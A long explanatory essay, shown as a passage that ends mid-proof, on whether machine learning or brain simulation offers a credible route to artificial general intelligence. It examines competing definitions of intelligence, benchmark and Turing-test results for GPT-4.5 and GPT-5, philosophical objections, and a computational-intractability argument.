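# Is there a credible route to artificial general intelligence? The dispute over machine learning and brain simulation

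## The claim that no credible route exists, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and even more about how to build such a machine. Most of the discussion is about two approaches, machine learning and brain simulation. In machine learning, which produced the chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s, a program improves by adjusting itself to examples or rewards. Brain simulation would copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think. Some critics hold that neither approach gives good reason to expect AGI, and many of them conclude that AGI is a long way off.

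Laid out in steps, their case goes like this:

(1) Present machine learning does not lead to general intelligence.

(2) Brain simulation, the main alternative, lacks a theory of what to simulate.

(3) No other route is credible.

(4) So there is no credible route to AGI today.

(5) So AGI is far off.

This section reconstructs the claim that no credible route exists from the arguments of different critics. The nearest thing to a single statement of it is a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary of the article by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, says that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software has to come from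 a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves judge each of these unlikely by 2045, partly because of a "complexity break", in which the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Kurzweil replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was attacking.

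The argument is weaker than the claim that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make that stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023) replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. If he is right, they have argued for a version of (4), which concerns today's tools. One can also accept (4) and be certain that AGI can exist, as the physicist David Deutsch did in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012). He argued that brains are physical objects and that, because computation is universal, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything physical objects do.

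### Networks, language models and neurons

A neural network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Each unit in the network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, after some simple distortion such as turning negative totals into zero. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Training repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. The computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answers and works out a single number, the loss, for how wrong the output was. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss L, and the computer moves each weight a little that way:

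new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and for large networks nobody fully knows them. Training can therefore yield a working system but no theory of why it works.

For a large language model (LLM), the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next piece of it, a word or part of a word. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. It is about 0.7 if the model gave that piece even odds, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. "Scaling" means training with more computation, data or weights but otherwise much the same method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the authors' direction, describes a power law that has held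 over several orders of magnitude, so that each doubling of an input reduces the loss by the same fraction. If the loss were proportional to C^−0.05 for computation C (an exponent chosen for illustration), each doubling would reduce it by about 3 per cent. Most of the dispute is about what a model with a lower loss will be able to do, which is a separate question.

Developers then train the model further with feedback. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of right answers. The model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker can be as simple as the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests that a program has to pass. An LLM trained this way can find solutions that were not in its training text. The method works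 less well on tasks where nobody can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Artificial networks took their vocabulary from the brain. A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons. When its voltage passes a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, along a fibre to other neurons. The fibre meets the next neuron at a synapse, usually a tiny gap across which the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, and brains learn through this plasticity. A weight in an artificial network roughly imitates a synapse's strength. How much else matters is unclear. The blog post *Think You Can Simulate A Brain?* quotes the psychologist Robert Epstein, who counts 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections and suggests that the basics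 of human intellect might also depend on the states of more than 1,000 proteins.

### What critics of machine learning deny

Premise (1) can be a weak claim or a much stronger one. Some critics may mean only that scaling up current methods will not reach AGI. Others mean that the whole present paradigm will fail, even with additions such as memory, software tools or modules for logical reasoning. A few seem to mean that machine learning contributes nothing, so the real work on AGI has yet to begin.

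The views of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, show how much these claims differ. As Sarma and colleagues describe his position, LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, however much they are scaled, because they lack world models (internal models of how things behave), sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. But his proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is also a learning system, which learns abstract representations of the world by observation instead of by predicting text. So he denies that scaling LLMs will work but still expects machine learning to reach human-level intelligence. Whether he also rejects "the present paradigm" depends on whether that term means LLMs or neural networks in general.

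Lists of objections have the same problem. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (AI Impacts, about 2019) uses "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no qualitatively new ideas. On that definition, a new kind of neural network that reached AGI would prove premise (1) right, even though it was machine learning. Many items on the list have the form "intelligence needs this capacity, and current methods cannot engineer it", and AI Impacts points out that a reader can reject either half.

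Deutsch comes closest to the view that machine learning contributes nothing. In 2012 he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and the summary of Deutsch and Siskin's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." His 2012 verdict predates LLMs. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were reporting competent performance in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, a large departure from the narrow systems of the decade before. Deutsch could accept this without changing his view, because he thinks the defining ability is to create new explanations and that an AGI differs in kind from every other program. That position makes his claim hard to test by looking at what systems can do.

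The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a version of this claim that is easier to check. It lists six problems (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability) and argues that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. Several of these are problems about learning, so a solution would presumably be a new kind of machine learning. "No progress" also looks too strong. Sarma and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of software tasks that models can finish half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of acceleration since. This would be hard to explain without some gain in planning or reliability.

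### What brain simulation would need

Critics of brain simulation mostly doubt that anyone knows what a simulation must include. Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not* says neuroscientists do not know because they lack a basic understanding of how brains work. An essay in The New Atlantis asks which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation can leave out. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays a comparison from Allen and Greaves, who said that a full diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate a bird flying.

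The neuroscientist Rodney Douglas made a different objection to the Human Brain Project, a large European simulation effort. He told BBC Science Focus that a description of the brain "is not an explanation of how it works". That is true, but a route to AGI does not need the explanation if the simulated copy of the brain works.

Whole brain emulation copies the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs, so it does need to get the parts right. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how it might be done. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, extract the map of connections, add a model of each type of neuron and run the result on a large computer. He thought this was mainly a matter of engineering, requiring very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".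 Allen and Greaves, however, deny that anyone understands the parts well enough to write the neuron models. The difficulty also depends on how much detail the simulation needs, and a 2008 roadmap by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg set out the candidate levels. Simple neuron models might be enough. But the physicist Richard Jones, cited in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book, argues that the simulation might have to go down to molecules, which he thinks makes the project infeasible.

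### The other routes

Premise (3) needs a list of routes to eliminate, and such lists have changed over time. The philosopher David Chalmers, writing in 2010, named direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution among the paths that had disappointed their pioneers. Allen and Greaves had their three sources of software a year later. The usual reference point is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives five paths:

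- artificial intelligence
- whole brain emulation
- biological cognition, meaning the enhancement of human brains, for example by genetic engineering
- brain–computer interfaces
- networks and organisations

Bostrom was writing about routes to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in virtually every domain, which need not be a machine. He thought brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to produce it, as *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* explains, and he saw enhanced humans partly as a help to the other paths, because smarter researchers would build AI or emulations sooner. That leaves artificial intelligence and emulation as the routes to AGI on his list.

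In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom divided artificial intelligence into designs that borrow a few principles from the brain, designs that work from mathematical first principles, and brute force, such as using genetic algorithms to search for intelligence as evolution did. By the book's rough calculation, fully rerunning evolution would take too much computing power to be feasible for a century, unless someone found a more efficient way. Neither his list nor the book's includes training one network on a vast store of text. That method fits best somewhere between borrowing from the brain and brute force, and Bostrom remarked that massive hardware could partly substitute for mathematical insight. Still, anyone who ruled out the named options one by one in 2014 could easily have missed the approach that came to dominate the field.

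Several unlikely routes can also add up to a likely outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that five routes each have an independent one-in-five chance of success by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. But independence is a generous assumption, since the routes would tend to fail together if a complexity brake slowed both brain science and AI research, as Allen and Greaves believed. The chance that at least one succeeds would then fall towards one in five.

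### What "credible" and "route" mean

Here, a route means a series of steps from current methods to AGI, where there is some reason to think each step is feasible. The endpoint depends on how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that the pathway could differ depending on whether the machine must match or exceed humans, and whether it must do so at all tasks, most or only some. For example, there could be a credible route to automating most paid work but not to reproducing every human ability.

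"Credible" is more ambiguous. If it means demonstrated, somebody must already have carried out the steps, and (4) is true of almost any technology that does not exist yet. If it means explained by theory, somebody must understand why the steps would produce intelligence. Deutsch asks for such an explanation. He thinks nobody can begin to guess what an AGI must do without Karl Popper's account of knowledge, which holds that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. But evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, and a trained network can work without one too, so the lack of a theory is a reason to doubt a route but far from proof that it fails.

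"Credible" may also mean that informed people judge the route likely to work. The answer then depends on what they are asked and who counts as informed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up LLMs was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The result does not show what they think of machine learning with new ideas added. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. No respondent from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, while 46 per cent of respondents from AGI conferences did.

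The argument is valid only if "credible" means the same thing throughout, and critics tend to shift its meaning. In premise (2), a route lacks credibility because no theory explains how it would work. The conclusion that AGI is far off is about likelihood, so it requires that the routes be unlikely to work soon, whether or not anyone can explain them.

### From no route today to a distant date

Even if (4) is true on every meaning of the word, (5) does not follow. The lack of a credible route is a fact about what people know now. A date depends on how long it takes to find a route and then to follow it, and the argument has no premise about either. Reports often treat the two claims as one. *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (TechRadar, 2025) reports that researchers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference warned that scaling had hit its limit and that AGI "remains far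 off" without a fundamental overhaul of how developers build and train AI. It gives no estimate of how long that overhaul would take.

In a 2018 passage quoted by AI Impacts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares human-level AI with two other hard problems. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and physicists first detected them in 2015, while controlled fusion has been described as forty years away for more than sixty years. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder than either and will take hundreds of years. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives an example of a problem that proved much easier than an expert believed. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus believed that no attack could beat trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, but within a year of publication a cryptanalyst had broken it with about 2¹⁰ steps of work. The commenter concedes that this rarely happens to old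 ciphers, and AGI has been an open problem since the 1950s. Analogies like these mostly show that estimates of AGI's difficulty depend heavily on the comparison chosen.

Several of the critics do not draw conclusion (5) themselves. Deutsch said there had been no progress, but still found it "plausible that just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". He reasoned that humans have general intelligence and apes lack it, so the information for it must fit into the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says the time needed is hard to predict because progress in basic science is hard to predict. Allen and Greaves did give a date, and AI Impacts objected that slow progress over a long distance does not show that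 researchers will miss a particular year unless both are measured.

AGI could also be near even if (4) is true, because present systems might help to find the route. An LLM that could never become an AGI might still be good enough at research to invent a design that could. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism that denies this, on the ground that inventing such a design takes conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. A critic who wants to infer (5) from (4) needs a claim of that kind, which is much more specific than premise (1).

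## What counts as general intelligence, and whether present systems have it

Premise (1) is false if machine learning has already produced general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that it has. Whether this is right depends partly on what LLMs can do and partly on what "general intelligence" means. Researchers use the phrase in at least four ways.

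### Four definitions

The oldest test is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. If interrogators cannot reliably do so, the machine passes. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) frames Turing's reasoning as a question: if a machine could imitate human behaviour on every topic, on what grounds could anyone call the human intelligent but not the machine? Strictly speaking, Turing asked whether machines can think. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

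In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given its prior knowledge and practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. This matters for testing because, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises, enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles with this in mind.

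Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, say that an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this they took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total, and 100 per cent would be AGI. The tasks resemble those that psychologists set people, such as recalling a list or finding the rule behind a pattern. Two OpenAI models scored as follows:

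| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable, and they left out physical abilities on purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature. Six fall outside the main ten: specialist knowledge and five abilities involving smell, touch and movement. If those six were added with equal weight, and GPT-5 got full marks for specialist knowledge and zero for the other five, its total would drop to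 about 42 per cent. A total can also hide a serious gap, since a model that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

The economic definition of AGI is based on whether machines can take over human work. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, "Replacement AI". They distinguish this from AGI, which seems right, since a machine could think as well as an educated adult but be too expensive to use or unable to do physical work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a worse test because products that aren't intelligent, such as the iPhone, have also made billions.

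Psychologists, by contrast, use "general intelligence" to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in the benchmark scores of 39 AI models. Among the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 per cent for those from September 2024 onwards, though the last figure comes from only four models. By this measure, general intelligence fell while the models were improving, so it can hardly be what people mean when they argue about AGI.

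### What the definitions say about GPT-5

GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but it is a good test case because detailed scores are available for it. Its predecessor GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test, so GPT-5 would probably pass one too with suitable instructions.

Chollet's definition has no pass mark, but some of GPT-5's scores are relevant to it. The model got two of the four points for discovering the principle behind a pattern. It got neither the one point for working out an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses nor any points for storing new information. GPT-5 therefore appears to have a great deal of skill but to be much worse at acquiring more.

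GPT-5 is a little over halfway to AGI on the ability profile. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to score 100 per cent within a year, because developers still had to solve problems such as continual learning and hallucination (the confident invention of facts). Newer models presumably score higher, but a model that could not store memories would get only 90 per cent even if it were perfect at everything else.

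The answer is clearest under the economic definition. GPT-5 cannot lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed, so it cannot replace human workers in general, however good it is at mathematics.

### The argument that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They take this to require both breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). There is no exact threshold, but people can recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

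They then reject requirements they consider unfair. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, San Diego, lists four: a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, think as humans do or surpass human ability. A person who fell short in these ways would still count as generally intelligent.

The next step is about evidence. People do not look inside each other's heads to check for understanding. They infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues ask for the same treatment for machines. This is an inference to the best explanation. If a stranger answers hard questions in many subjects, intelligence explains it better than luck or a hidden script does. No single test is decisive, so they look at evidence of increasing difficulty:

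- The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that the best LLMs have reached the expert level. They do not require revolutionary discoveries, since hardly any human makes one, and they conclude that LLMs have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do.

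The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* article for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because many people use "AGI" for a machine that could do most human jobs, and a system can be as intelligent as an individual human, in the article's sense, without being able to do most of those jobs.

### The Turing test of GPT-4.5

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a good experiment on the lowest level of evidence. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) The researchers ran Turing's three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each of the 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The systems were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, the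 older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 185 of 254 games (73 per cent) when it was told to play a character. The character was an introverted 19-year-old who was interested in internet culture, used slang and wrote very short messages. When GPT-4.5 was given only a basic instruction to convince the interrogator, its rate fell to 36 per cent. ELIZA's rate was 23 per cent, so the interrogators were not just guessing.

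Jones and Bergen's Turing test results are strong evidence that GPT-4.5 can seem human for five minutes, but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of being human. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They are less troubled by the effect of the instructions given to the model, because a developer could train a model to behave the same way without them.

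The five-minute limit may also have helped GPT-4.5 pass as human. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and only one mistook the LLM for a person. But that LLM was GPT-4, which had also done worse than GPT-4.5 in short games. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported that GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of online games, against 66 per cent for humans. Testing a newer model with no time limit would show how much the limit mattered.

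None of this does much damage to the argument in *Nature*, which relies far more on the expert-level results than on conversation.

### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues consider ten objections, and often answer by asking whether anyone would make the same demand of a person. Daily Nous quotes several of these answers. When critics say that LLMs have no goals of their own, Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. When critics say that LLMs have no bodies, they mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who communicates only by radio.

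In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. He thinks the alien example shows only that something without a body could be intelligent, not that it could be generally intelligent. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require motor control, which humans have. They could reply that motor control is not a cognitive task, but then they would need to say what makes a task cognitive.

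Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming rarer and that humans have false memories and biases too. This addresses the claim that an intelligent system never makes things up, but not another commenter's point that a human expert can say roughly where their knowledge is weak, while nobody can predict where an LLM will go wrong. Researchers can test whether a given model has this problem by comparing its stated confidence with its errors.

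The disagreement centers on whether intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns. A child can learn a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. The chess example assumes that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do now, a view Chollet rejected by distinguishing intelligence from skill.

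### Whether benchmark results show generality

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published on his newsletter. They accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing success on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with real-world flexibility. Developers sometimes train models on the tests or on very similar material. Creatures can also do well at a task without the ability it seems to require. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

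Marcus is right that benchmark success does not entail generality, but Chen and colleagues need only show that generality explains the success better than the alternatives do. A narrow explanation is enough for the pigeons, which had one skill. It is harder to find one for a system that does well in mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. The sceptic's best alternative is that most of the test questions, or close variants of them, were in the models' training data. Researchers can check this by setting problems that are new to the models, and the dispute should largely depend on the results.

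The reply also contains stronger evidence than the pigeons. When LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. Chen and colleagues accept that an intelligent machine may work differently from a human, so a difference in method alone would not be a problem for them, but this difference makes the models' answers worse.

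The economic evidence is weaker. Marcus and his co-authors cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of economic efficiency, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. They also find general intelligence hard to reconcile with reports that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But firms can be slow to use a capable system, and some of the studies of workplace tasks cited in the reply date from 2023, before the models Chen and colleagues discuss.

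Marcus and his co-authors complain partly that others have weakened the term AGI. They say it used to mean robust competence across many environments, and they cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also argue that behaviour reveals little about the processes behind it, because very different processes can produce similar behaviour. That argument is in tension with *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote and which measures AGI entirely by performance on tasks.

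### Whether a known mechanism explains the behaviour away

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing humans and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci argues that an LLM's seemingly intelligent behaviour can be explained without assuming intelligence, because engineers built it to predict the next piece of text and this mechanism is enough to account for what it does. There is no such rival explanation for human behaviour, since nobody fully understands how the human mind works. Vannacci thinks that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

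The asymmetry is real, but Vannacci overstates how much engineers know. They know how they trained the network but mostly not what rules it follows, and saying that it predicts the next word does not explain how it reached the answer to a new maths problem. Text prediction is also only part of the training, since reinforcement learning follows it.

It is also hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, because a computer's behaviour always follows from its mechanism. If a complete explanation of a mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete explanation of the brain would show that humans are not intelligent. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but on his test nobody could have evidence of it in a machine they understood.

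The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, makes a better argument from the same asymmetry. He argues that an enormous look-up table with a good reply to every possible stage of every typed conversation would pass the Turing test, but nobody would think it intelligent. So output is not enough, and a careful judge also considers what they know about where it came from. A glance in a grocery shop is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not if you know that lots of people have been making convincing fakes.

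Maudlin is right that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence. However, the lookup table is impossible to build, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. He accepts that no such table could exist and says his point is conceptual. But size matters to the inference, because a system far too small to store its answers must work at least some of them out, and the question is then how it does so. Maudlin replies that LLMs themselves prove that an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

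Evidence about how LLMs produce their answers would help more. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor points to studies of the circuits inside LLMs and to cases where models pick up new patterns from the text they are given. The contributor thinks these are hard to explain as blending of the training data, but still doubts that LLMs are at human level.

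### Whether it is intelligence at all

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) first criticizes the definition of intelligence by performance on cognitive tasks. He finds it circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just tasks that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad. He argues that we cannot use it to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could not use that definition to prove he had found gold and not pyrite. And he thinks it describes the effects of intelligence, such as mathematics and science, but not intelligence itself. In his view, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

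The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because Chen and colleagues name the domains they mean and use humans as the standard. The other two charges are stronger. If intelligence is something more than the ability to do the tasks, a list of tasks that LLMs can do does not show that they have it.

Feser goes further and says that people already know that LLMs lack it. Stage magicians use ordinary methods, so what they do cannot be real magic. In the same way, he argues, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning, so better programs will only produce better imitations. He therefore rejects any appeal to inference to the best explanation here, because he thinks the point is a conceptual one about the methods, which more evidence would not change.

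But neurons also respond to physical signals. If a brain can do this and still understand, Feser needs a further argument that a computer cannot, and the comparison with stage magic is not one. (He makes a longer case in *Immortal Souls*.) A reader of his blog asked whether there is anything specific that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, machines could take over every job and every branch of science even if Feser is right, and his objection would have no bearing on when that might happen.

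### Facts and words

One way to sort these disputes is to ask which would remain if everyone agreed on every measurement. Such agreement would settle most of the argument over benchmark scores. Whether models do well on problems unlike anything in their training is a factual question, and so is whether they can detect when they are likely to be wrong. How a network arrives at its answers is also a factual question, but it is much harder to investigate.

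The disputes about bodies, goals and speed of learning would remain. Chen and Story both know that an LLM has no body, and no one in the debate thinks that LLMs learn language from as little data as children do. They disagree about whether these things should count in judging intelligence. One contributor to Leiter Reports compares "human intelligence" with "game", a word that people use easily but cannot define. Feser's objection would also remain, but he would deny that it is about words. He thinks there is a fact about whether a machine grasps meaning, and that no test of behaviour can reveal it.

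Anyone who defends premise (1) therefore has to say which definition they are using. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, they need evidence that LLMs fail on unfamiliar problems in ways that educated humans do not. If they use the ability profile, they can point to gaps that existed in 2025, but they also have to show that further machine learning will not fill them.

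## Arguments that learning from data cannot succeed even in principle

A proof that no learning method can produce human-like intelligence would establish premise (1) however well GPT-5 or its successors score. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building a human-like system from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the learning would take far too long. They grant that the mind may be a kind of computation, and so that a machine could in principle have one.

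Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this is a conjecture. The proof depends on it, as do many results in the field, and critics have not challenged the proof on this point.

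### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of what people do in different situations. They make the job as easy as they can. The records contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia can collect more at will, and any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet. They call the problem AI-by-Learning:

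- **Given:** a whole number K, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is a behaviour.
- **Task:** find a program of length at most K, for an algorithm A, such that with probability at least δ(n)

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score that A would get by choosing at random. K is the memory available for the program. δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

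Dr. Ingenia needs a reasonable chance of finding a program that acts like a human slightly more often than random choice would. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, ten of them are human-like in any given situation, and n = 100. Random choice would then produce human-like behaviour 1 per cent of the time. If the required margin over chance, ε(n), is 1/n², a program only has to do so 1.01 per cent of the time.

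The proof connects this to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special link to human behaviour:

- **Given:** a way of drawing samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit; a whole number k; and a promise that one of two cases holds. In the "perfect" case, some efficient program of length at most k always gets y right from x. In the "chance" case, no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.
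- **Question:** which case is it?

The extra term in the "chance" case is tiny, about 10⁻³⁰ if c is one half and n is 10,000. A result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* implies that no tractable method can tell the two cases apart, even though they are so different, assuming that even methods that make random choices cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

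1. Suppose that some tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation, each y as a behaviour and k as the memory limit. There are two behaviours and one is right, so random choice scores 1/2.
3. Run M on the samples many times. Test each program it produces on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. In the "perfect" case a good program exists, so each run of M has a reasonable chance of finding one that beats 1/2. If that chance is one in a hundred, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004.
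5. In the "chance" case no program that fits in the memory does noticeably better than 1/2, so the best one will not either.
6. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds. M and the tests together take a tractable number of steps, so they solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which Hirahara's result rules out. So M does not exist.

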